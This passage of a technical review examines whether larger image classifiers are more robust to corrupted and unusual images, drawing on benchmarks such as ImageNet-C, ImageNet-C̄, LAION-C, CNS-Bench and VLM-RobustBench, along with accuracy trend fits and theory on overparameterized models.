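Researchers have also tested ViT-22B on a benchmark that compares models with people on the same distorted pictures. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 responses from 90 observers in a laboratory. Observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned image that interrupted further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. The researchers converted the models' 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories.

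The benchmark has 17 test sets. Twelve apply a distortion, in most cases at several strengths:

- uniform noise and reduced contrast
- low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail as blur does, and high-pass filtering, which keeps only the fine detail
- greyscale, false colours and rotation
- two changes to the image's spatial frequencies, and three kinds of local scrambling called eidolons

The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs restyled as paintings, and images with conflicting shape and texture. Noise, contrast and low-pass filtering are the closest to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The benchmark has no equivalent of snow, fog or JPEG compression.

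Besides accuracy, the benchmark measures whether a model and a person fail on the same pictures. If $o$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies, the error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree by chance on $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$ of pictures. If they actually agree on 92%, their error consistency is only about 0.16.

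Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models. The best ones beat the human observers on 12 of the 17 sets, including noise and contrast. People remained better on low-pass filtering, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and the images with conflicting shape and texture. The amount of training data had the largest effect on accuracy. Noisy Student's EfficientNet-L2 beat the human average by a wide margin with only 480 million parameters, so a model does not need billions of parameters to beat that average.

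The short exposure makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass, but people would probably score higher with more time.

Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues tested three versions of ViT-22B, fine-tuned at 224, 384 and 560 pixels. The 224-pixel version had the highest accuracy of any model in their comparison, the 384-pixel version came closest to human accuracy across the tests, and the 560-pixel version had the most human-like errors. The highest resolution did not give the best accuracy on distorted images, as was also the case for MAE and ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C.

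On images whose shape and texture conflict, the 384-pixel version of ViT-22B followed the shape in 87% of its decisions, compared with 96% for people and 20 to 30% for most models. ViT-22B lies close to the trend relating clean accuracy to corruption error, which suggests that any benefit from this preference for shape on ImageNet-C already shows up in its clean accuracy.

These results cannot isolate the effect of size, because the competing models differ from ViT-22B in training data and method as well as parameter count. They are also averages over all 17 sets, so they do not show the results for noise and contrast separately.

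### Gains per doubling of parameters

For the linear probes, the table divides each gain in accuracy by the number of times the parameter count doubled, so that different increases in model size can be compared on the same scale.

| Test set | 86M to 307M (points per doubling) | 307M to 3.9B (points per doubling) | 3.9B to 21.7B (points per doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
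| ImageNet-V2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Renditions | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 8.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The gains shrink on every test as models grow. Corruption accuracy follows the same pattern when the two studies' results are combined, rising by 3.8 points per doubling of parameter count from ViT-B/16 to ViT-H/14 and by 1.0 point per doubling from ViT-H/14 to ViT-22B.

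Gains in percentage points shrink partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. In log odds, the gain per doubling still falls by about two-thirds on corrupted images, and on ImageNet it falls by about 90% between the first and last steps in the table.

SEER's gains also shrink as the models grow. Goyal and colleagues report ImageNet-A accuracy that starts at 19.6%, in a series whose smallest model has 40 million parameters, and reaches 43.6% at 693 million and 52.7% at 10 billion. Accuracy therefore rises by at least 5.8 points per doubling up to 693 million parameters and by 2.4 points per doubling above that. They describe accuracy as rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, but that would require an equal gain for every doubling.

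Training data may explain some of the slowdown in the transformers. ViT-e trained on more images than ViT-L, which adds to the gains in the middle of the range, while ViT-22B trained on the same images as ViT-e. Extra parameters helped more with more data in the grid of two ResNets, so ViT-22B might have improved more with a larger training set.

The slowdown on clean images also depends on how the researchers adapted the models. With converted JFT labels and no ImageNet training, clean accuracy rises by 0.8 points per doubling of parameter count from ViT-L to ViT-e and by 0.7 from ViT-e to ViT-22B. This comparison makes the last step look somewhat better, because ViT-e was barely better than ViT-G, which is half its size.

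As of October 2026, there appear to be no published results on corrupted images for any image classifier larger than ViT-22B. DINOv3, released two years after ViT-22B, has less than a third as many parameters.

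## Corruptions that web-trained models have probably not seen

Many of the largest models learned from web images, some of which are already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests such models on unfamiliar corruptions. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, and easily found pictures resembling all four groups of ImageNet-C corruptions. A model may therefore have a low error on ImageNet-C only because it saw similar corruptions in training. This doubt applies to the Instagram ResNeXts and to DINOv3's mCE of 19.6.

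Familiarity may still help in practice, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that results on synthetic corruptions correlate with results on corruptions in real photographs. The objection matters for the claim about scale because varied training images, rather than extra parameters, could explain large models' low errors.

Earlier exposure to corrupted web images is a weaker explanation for gains within a scaling family, where every size learns from the same images. ConvNeXt and the masked autoencoders improved with size when trained only on ImageNet-1k, so web images cannot explain their gains. In families trained on web data, however, a larger network might learn more than a smaller one from the same few corrupted images.

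### How much exposure is enough

A network may need very little exposure to a corruption in training to become robust to it. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) added impulse noise to some training images and motion blur to the others, then tested the networks on impulse noise. Error stayed low unless almost none of the training images had impulse noise. They suggest that networks can memorise rare examples.

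They also measured how closely training augmentations resemble test corruptions. If $\hat f(x)$ is the list of features that a trained network computes for image $x$, the effect of an alteration $t$ is the average change in those features:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The distance from a set $A$ of sampled augmentations to a corruption $c$ is the distance to the nearest sample:

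$$d(A,c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

Mintun and colleagues measure the distance from a corruption to the nearest augmented sample because one similar augmentation can help even if all the others are very different. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error. An augmentation can resemble a corruption in ways that are not obvious, as when overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something close to motion blur.

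### ImageNet-C̄

To test whether robustness extends to other corruptions, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new ones and kept the ten whose effects on a model's features differed most from those of the ImageNet-C corruptions. The new test set, ImageNet-C̄, includes sparkles, checkerboard gaps, concentric waves and several artificial noise patterns. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 makes about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, so a higher error on the new set can't come from greater overall difficulty.

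The last column of the table, which was calculated separately, is each model's advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C̄ divided by its advantage on ImageNet-C.

| Model | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C̄ error (%) | Share of advantage kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | none |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
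| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |
| ResNeXt-101 32×8d, Instagram | 38.1 | 39.2 | 93 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square regions of the training images, loses most of its advantage on the new corruptions, while the Instagram ResNeXt keeps nearly all of its own. Familiarity with the 15 ImageNet-C types therefore explains little of the ResNeXt's lead over ResNet-50.

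The 93% result is less conclusive than it looks. Some of the ResNeXt's lead over ResNet-50 on both test sets comes from its larger size and different design. Mintun and colleagues also adapted some corruptions from online image filters, so people may have posted photographs with similar effects on Instagram.

Only one size of this ResNeXt was tested, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of parameter count. ConvNeXt's improvement with size on ImageNet-C̄ is better evidence of that effect because it involved no web data.

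### Six distortions for web-trained models

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to contain distortions that are rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the image with other pictures of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts rectangular regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, slanted strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and similar figures.
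- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

Each distortion has five levels. At the strongest level, either people or a ViT-B can only guess. On average, Stickers hides 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest.

Because people can't easily choose among 1,000 labels, the benchmark groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair. It has 273 photographs per broad class and 131,040 distorted images in all. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 6%.

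### How unfamiliar are the distortions?

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. One is that a search of LAION easily finds pictures like those in ImageNet-C. This supports the view that ImageNet-C is familiar to these models, especially if a network can learn from a few examples, but it doesn't show that LAION lacks pictures like those in LAION-C. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist online, and a public program for making glitch art inspired the code for LAION-C's Glitched corruption.

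Another reason is difficulty. The accuracies of different models level off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but remain low and widely spread on LAION-C. Using the same 16 classes makes this comparison fairer, but even a familiar distortion can be difficult if it destroys information. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their two test sets.

The remaining evidence is a distance between sets of images. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features:

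$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Measured with CLIP features, the distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Both test sets start from ImageNet photographs, so most of this gap probably comes from the distortions. But stronger distortions also tend to change the features more, so the gap reflects severity as well as novelty.

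FID also compares whole collections of images. In the experiment with impulse noise and motion blur, a distance between averages kept growing as the noisy images became rarer, while the error hardly changed. A better test would measure the distance from each LAION-C distortion to the most similar images in LAION. LAION-C is probably less familiar to the models than ImageNet-C, but the evidence doesn't prove that they had never seen such distortions.

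### Accuracy on LAION-C as models grow

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and published detailed scores for 16 of them. The table pairs models of the same general design and gives approximate parameter counts.

Two tables in the study give different scores for one model on Geometric Shapes and Stickers, so the published scores for these two distortions are less certain than the rest. One column therefore averages only the other four. The last column shows the larger model's LAION-C accuracy as predicted from the smaller model's, using a trend explained below.

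| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | LAION-C accuracy (%) | Four distortions (%) | Predicted LAION-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION | 86 | 85.4 | 36.4 | 40.5 | none |
| ViT-H/14, LAION | 632 | 88.6 | 57.3 | 63.6 | 52 |
| ConvNeXt-B, LAION | 89 | 87.6 | 42.3 | 45.0 | none |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, LAION | 846 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 63.9 | 47 |
| BEiT-v2 Base | 86 | 85.6 | 42.2 | 51.9 | none |
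| BEiT-v2 Large | 304 | 87.4 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 51 |
| DenseNet-201 | 20 | 77.3 | 19.2 | 22.8 | none |
| DenseNet-161 | 29 | 77.3 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 19 |

The larger model in every pair is more accurate, with or without the two doubtful distortions, although the DenseNets barely differ. This supports the weak form of the claim about scale for distortions that the models have probably seen rarely or never.

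The predictions come from a least-squares line fitted separately to the 16 published scores:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{LAION\text{-}C}})=2.19\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}})-4.24$$

The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.94, so clean accuracy predicts accuracy on these unusual distortions well. The slope isn't directly comparable with the 1.474 found for ImageNet-C, because clean accuracy here is measured over 1,000 classes and LAION-C accuracy over 16. Fitting only the ten most accurate models gives a slope of about 2.5 and leads to the same conclusions.

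Evidence for the strong form is mixed. ViT-H/14 and ConvNeXt-XXL beat their predictions by about 6 and 7 points, while BEiT-v2 Large falls 3 points short. BEiT-v2 is the best controlled of the three pairs, since both models share a patch size, resolution and training method. The two ConvNeXts differ in fine-tuning data, and the two ViTs differ in patch size and resolution.

The apparent extra benefit of size disappears when the comparison starts from a different ViT-B, one with 16-pixel patches that was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Its clean accuracy is 85.5%, almost the same as that of ViT-B/32, but its LAION-C accuracy is 47.1%, nearly 11 points higher. Starting from this model, the trend predicts 62% for ViT-H/14, which is more than the actual 57.3%.

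This comparison also counts against a simple version of the exposure objection, that web data alone makes a model good at these distortions. ViT-B/32 was pretrained on about 2 billion web images, but it did worse than a model of the same size pretrained on about 13 million ImageNet-21k images.

Larger models don't always score higher. A ViT-L pretrained on OpenAI's 400 million captioned images scores 57.8%, slightly above ViT-H/14, though it has half the parameters and was pretrained on a fifth as many images. EVA-02, a transformer trained partly by filling in masked patches, scores 66.8% with about 300 million parameters, while an earlier EVA model with about a billion parameters scores 67.5%.

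ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank models similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.66. If there are no ties, about 83% of model pairs are in the same order on both. ImageNet-C therefore still gives useful information about web-trained models, even though familiarity with its corruptions may inflate their scores.

### Fine-tuning on the distortions

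To check that LAION-C is solvable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions applied. The table gives its accuracy before and after fine-tuning, the best score among the 16 classifiers, and the results of their experiment with people.

| Distortion | ViT-H/14 before (%) | ViT-H/14 after (%) | Best classifier (%) | Best person (%) | Average person (%) |
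|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

Accuracy on Stickers improves most, from 24.6% to 67.4%. The breakdown by level in the study's appendix implies a smaller rise for Stickers, from about 45% to 61%, and a much larger one for Geometric Shapes, from about 12% to 90%. The study doesn't explain the discrepancy, but accuracy rises substantially in both sets of figures.

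The experiment shows that most of the distorted images still contain enough information to identify the object, so lost information alone can't explain the models' low scores. The exception is the strongest level of Stickers, where accuracy reaches only 14% after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on distorted images raises accuracy by about 30 points, averaged over the six distortions, without adding parameters. Going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 adds 21. The web contains far fewer examples of any one distortion than the fine-tuning set did, so exposure during ordinary pretraining may have a smaller effect. It could still explain much of the difference between an ImageNet model and a web-trained one on ImageNet-C.

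### People and classifiers on the same pictures

Nineteen students each classified 600 distorted images in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. Geirhos and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds in their experiments.

The best classifier clearly beats the best person on Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers. On the other three distortions they are within about four points of each other, with the person ahead on Mosaic. Li and colleagues describe this as a change from only a few years earlier, when people far outperformed models on unfamiliar distortions.

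This supports part of the case for scale, even though the same study criticises ImageNet-C. The best large models match or beat people on the new distortions, whereas models that had only learned to handle familiar blur and compression should have done badly. But their success depends on training method and data as well as size, and EVA-02 reaches this level with only about 300 million parameters.

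The comparison slightly favours the classifiers. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person on each distortion is the best of about six, while the best classifier is the best of 16.

Li and colleagues suspect that the classifiers use parts of the background when Stickers or Geometric Shapes hides the object. A classifier that recognises a boat from the surrounding water would do well on this test but could fail on a boat in a garage. Error consistency between people and models stays below about 0.45, so people and models often fail on different pictures.

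### Generated weather and artistic styles

CNS-Bench uses images from an image generator to test more natural changes, including snow, fog, sandstorms, cartoons and tattoos. All of these are common online, so web-trained models may have seen them. The benchmark still helps separate the effect of model size from the effect of exposure to such images because it includes model families trained only on ImageNet-1k, such as DeiT3, a series of vision transformers with a modern training recipe.

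The table gives Dünkel and colleagues' results for DeiT3, with approximate parameter counts. Both error measures use AlexNet as the baseline, as on ImageNet-C.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | mCE | Relative mCE | Accuracy with no change (%) | Accuracy at strongest level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-S | 22 | 40.0 | 74.7 | 92 | 77 |
| DeiT3-M | 39 | 38.7 | 75.8 | 92 | 78 |
| DeiT3-B | 87 | 39.6 | 61.0 | 91 | 79 |
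| DeiT3-L | 304 | 38.2 | 57.4 | 91 | 80 |
| DeiT3-H | 632 | 35.3 | 58.3 | 92 | 81 |

Larger models generally do better, though neither error measure falls at every step. Dünkel and colleagues asked whether size has any effect beyond its effect on clean accuracy. They used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities vary together after removing their linear relation to a third:

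$$\rho_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xz}\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ is model size, $y$ is accuracy on the changed images and $z$ is clean accuracy. For DeiT3 the result was −0.358, so at a given clean accuracy, larger models tended to do slightly worse on the changed images. The paper attributes the improvement to higher clean accuracy rather than to extra parameters. This supports the weak form of the claim and counts against the strong form, though five model sizes are a small sample.

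The conclusion also depends on which images define clean accuracy. On generated images with no change applied, DeiT3-S and DeiT3-H have the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point, but at the strongest level of change DeiT3-H leads by 4 points. With the unchanged generated images as the baseline, the larger model is more robust than its clean accuracy explains.

In other families, the effect of size depends on the measure. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, relative mCE, which measures the accuracy lost to corruption, falls from 95.4 to 79.0, while mCE, which measures total error on corrupted images, rises slightly from 49.3 to 49.8. DINOv2's ViT-L has a lower mCE than the much larger ViT-g (29.8 compared with 32.1), whereas ViT-g has the lower mCE on ImageNet-C.

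Comparisons between families are less reliable here. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP and DINOv2 to remove generated images that no longer showed the intended object. This may also have removed images that are difficult for those two families, which would inflate their scores.

### Multimodal models

Li and colleagues also tested two multimodal models from 2024, which answer written questions about pictures. On a sample of LAION-C, GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both slightly below ViT-H/14. OpenAI and Google have not published the models' parameter counts, so we can't tell from these scores whether size made a difference.

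*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested newer open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It applied 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths, to the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions. Many of these alterations also appear in ImageNet-C, so this is not mainly a test of unfamiliar corruption.

The table shows results on MMBench, the set that depends more on the images, for the three model families with more than one size. The average loss is calculated separately from the published measures. An alteration counts as a severe failure if it removes more than a tenth of a model's clean accuracy.

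| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average loss (points) | Severe failures (% of alterations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 88.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 90.2 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 90.7 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 86.3 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 89.1 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 86.6 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| Molmo2 4B | 88.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Molmo2 8B | 88.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that severe failures do not correlate with parameter count, and model family matters more than size in these results. The largest model in each family loses slightly less on average than the smallest, but the differences are below one point and the sample has only 869 questions. Qwen3-VL 30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so its total size exaggerates the difference from the 4B model.

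On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions, Qwen3-VL's average accuracy loss from altered images grows with model size. The 4B model gains about half a point, while the 30B model loses about two. Having the images raises the 4B model's accuracy by only 7 points, compared with 17 for the 30B model, so the larger model has more accuracy to lose when they are altered. The 30B model is still more accurate on altered images.

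The worst failures came from changes to the layout or resolution of the image. Models lost up to 34 points on the enlargement test and an average of about 10 on upside-down images. They lost 8 points with mild glass blur, but less than 2 with a strong reduction in brightness. Familiarity could explain part of this pattern, since dark photographs are probably much more common online than upside-down ones. Saxena and colleagues suggest instead that the failures occur because these changes disturb the small patches into which vision transformers divide an image.

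## Trends fitted over hundreds of models, and what they imply for scale

Many of the comparisons so far rely on a clean-accuracy trend fitted to only 15 ResNets. Two studies measured far more models, and their results help check how well such a trend holds, which models lie above it, and whether those are the larger models.

### Two large testbeds

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They plotted the results on logit axes and fitted each trend line only to the 78 standard models. Of the others, 86 were trained or designed for robustness, and 30 were trained on much more data.

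Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted the results on probit axes. Most of their results on corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C.

| Test images | Kind of change | Study | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs | Miller and colleagues | 0.996 |
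| CIFAR-10.2 | newly collected photographs | Miller and colleagues | 0.997 |
| ObjectNet | unusual poses and backgrounds | Taori and colleagues | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | single video frames | Taori and colleagues | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | corruption | Miller and colleagues | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10-C, brightness | corruption | Miller and colleagues | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | corruption | Miller and colleagues | 0.44 |

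The linear fit is nearly perfect for re-collected photographs and much less regular for corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, Miller and colleagues found clear linear trends for eight types: fog, brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic stretching, spatter and saturation. Several other types had no linear trend, and Gaussian noise was among the worst. Miller and colleagues leave open why ImageNet-C gives better fits than CIFAR-10-C.

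The trend can also fail outside photography. In one test, models learned to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and then classified images from another, where staining and imaging differed. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so clean accuracy would be a poor guide to robustness in that setting.

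### A line through 57 ordinary networks

Taori and colleagues publish each model's average accuracy on corrupted images but no $R^2$ for that average. A separate least-squares fit to 57 of the ordinary ImageNet-only networks in their table gives

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{corrupted}})=1.467\;\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}})-1.925$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.94. This is almost exactly the line found earlier for the 15 ResNets, which had a slope of 1.474 and an intercept of −1.923. The agreement is reassuring because the 57 networks include many other designs, from AlexNet to EfficientNet-B5. The two averages also cover similar corruptions. Taori and colleagues count 38, but these are the 19 ImageNet-C types, nearly all in two versions (stored files and images corrupted in memory), plus greyscale.

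The networks typically lie almost 3 points from this line, about twice as far as the 15 ResNets lay from theirs. A gap of one or two points between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is unusually robust.

The slope also depends on the weakest networks. Leaving out the four with clean accuracy below 61% raises it to 1.64, which is steep enough to explain nearly all of the apparent extra robustness of the larger DenseNet and ResNeXt. The slope matters even more for the largest models, whose clean accuracy lies beyond the range of the fit. At ViT-22B's clean accuracy of 90.4%, the flatter line gives a corruption accuracy of about 80% and the steeper one about 82%. ViT-22B's measured 83.7% is 4 points above the flatter line and only about 1 point above the steeper one.

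### Size and training data around the line

Parameter count does not separate the robust networks from the fragile ones among the 57. GoogLeNet, one of the smaller networks, lies 5.6 points above the line, while VGG-19, with 144 million parameters, lies 5.0 points below it. These two also differ in design and training recipe, so series of related models are more informative. The table gives distances from the line of slope 1.467 and the effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 that Taori and colleagues report.

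| Model | Pretraining beyond ImageNet | Distance on corrupted images (points) | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | none | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-152 | none | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | none | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | none | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| ResNet-50x1 | ImageNet-21k | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| ResNet-152x4 | ImageNet-21k | +1.8 | −0.3 |
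| ResNeXt-101 32×8d | none | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 32×8d | Instagram | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 32×48d | Instagram | −0.6 | +1.3 |

Going from EfficientNet-B0 to B5 raises corruption accuracy by 16 points, all but 1.5 of which follow from higher clean accuracy. The largest ImageNet-21k ResNet gains about three points relative to the smallest, and the Instagram ResNeXts lose about two as they get wider. The differences of 1.5, three and two points are no larger than the ordinary scatter around the fitted line, so the table gives little support to the strong form of the claim about scale.

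Miller and colleagues tested the effect of model size more directly. For CIFAR-10 images with added fog, they varied the depth of a ResNet from 18 to 101 layers, along with its learning rate and other settings. They also varied the number of random features in a simpler classifier from one to 16,384. All these models stayed close to the existing line, which still fitted with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The result covers only one corruption and small images, but a very wide range of model sizes.

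Training data separates the models somewhat better. Most of the highly accurate models above the ImageNet-V2 line had been trained on more data, and the Instagram images moved the 32×8d ResNeXt up on both tests. However, a ResNet-101 pretrained on 300 million JFT images has an effective robustness of −0.2 points on ImageNet-V2, although it lies about 2.6 points above the line on corrupted images. The amount of data is therefore not enough to predict the result. When Taori and colleagues trained on smaller random samples of ImageNet, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the line.

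Robustness to corruption is also a poor predictor of robustness to other changes. Among models outside the standard group, effective robustness on corrupted images has a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The correlation is higher for single video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52 on two test sets, perhaps because video frames are often blurred or compressed.

### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

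The testbeds mostly contain fully trained models, so they don't capture the temporary effective robustness that Andreassen and colleagues found during fine-tuning. The researchers measured pretrained models, including ResNets pretrained on JFT, after every epoch. Effective robustness disappeared even as accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 kept rising. Models that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

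On CIFAR-10, the peak rose with model size and with larger, more varied pretraining sets. Size can therefore contribute some robustness that does not show up when the finished model is tested. This may partly explain why large fine-tuned models tend to lie so close to the trend.

Andreassen and colleagues saw the same loss of effective robustness with different learning rates and loss functions, and when they trained only the final layer. None of the remedies they tried kept effective robustness high at high clean accuracy. On ObjectNet and artistic renditions, however, the largest ResNet still had some effective robustness at the end of training.

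They did not test corrupted images, so the rise and fall may not occur on ImageNet-C. Even if it does, stopping early would not necessarily reduce mistakes.

### Why corruption accuracy follows clean accuracy

The two-class model of Miller and colleagues, in which corruption shrinks the distance between classes and increases their scatter, explains why the trend is straight but not where the line lies. In that model, a classifier with 50% accuracy on clean images also scores 50% on corrupted ones, whereas the line through the 57 networks gives 13%. The mismatch is unsurprising because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 50% is far above chance.

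Another explanation is the similarity of models' predictions. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* proves that accuracies must fall near a line if those predictions are similar enough and the data does not change too much. Consistent with this, Andreassen and colleagues found that their models at peak robustness made unusually different predictions from standard ones, and correctly classified 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong. On this account, a larger model stays on the line as long as it makes the same kinds of mistakes as smaller ones, but fewer.

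#### Error in noise and distance to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect random noise with the small, deliberate changes used in adversarial tests. They assume that, near a given image, a flat boundary separates correct answers from errors. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ causes an error with probability $\mu$, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

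$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$ away from the original. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the average noisy image, even though 99% of noisy images cause no mistake.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the nearest errors they could find for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Most images fell close to the prediction. The paper also uses a theorem that holds for any model. If a set of errors has probability $\mu$ below 50%, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$.

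The formula suggests why adding parameters might help much more against noise than against an adversary. If a larger model cuts its error rate in noise tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.31, so an attacker needs only about a third more distortion.

This account alone does not explain the clean-accuracy trend, because it relates two kinds of altered image to each other. It also assumes independent noise in every pixel, which describes fog and blur poorly.

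#### Theory of models with more parameters than data

A third line of theory directly examines the effect of extra parameters. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) studies a simple model that passes each input through fixed random weights and trains only a final linear layer. The number of random features represents model size. The inputs change between training and testing, but the rule for labeling them does not, an assumption also built into ImageNet-C.

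Once features outnumber training examples, adding more features never increases the variance part of the error, which comes from chance differences between training sets. The bias, or systematic part, doesn't increase either, provided the shift meets a certain condition. Without that condition, bias can go up and down as the model grows. Under the stated conditions, the gap in error between two test distributions also never widens.

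These theorems support the weak form of the claim about scale but not the strong one, because the gap can shrink along an ordinary trend. They also describe regression with fixed features, whereas real classifiers learn their features and can do worse as they grow, as ViT-L did under the older ImageNet-1k recipe.

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) finds a limit to the benefit of overparameterization in linear regression. It divides the data into a few strong directions, which carry the signal, and many weak ones. A shift multiplies the variance by $\alpha$ along the strong directions and by $\beta$ along the weak ones. With $n$ training examples and effectively $R_k$ weak directions, the model tolerates any $\beta$ that grows more slowly than $R_k/n$. More overparameterized models therefore tolerate larger shifts in the weak directions. The tolerable $\alpha$ does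 not depend on $R_k$, so extra parameters don't add protection against shifts in the strong directions.

If fine detail corresponds to the weak directions and overall contrast to the strong ones, increasing model size should help more with noise and compression than with fog and contrast. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 loosely fits this prediction, since it helped much more with JPEG compression than with fog and contrast. But a single pair of networks is weak evidence, and the match between image features and directions in the theory is only an analogy.

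### A measure based on spatial frequencies

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, studies robustness by examining which parts of an image a network uses. Any image is a sum of patterns of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture.

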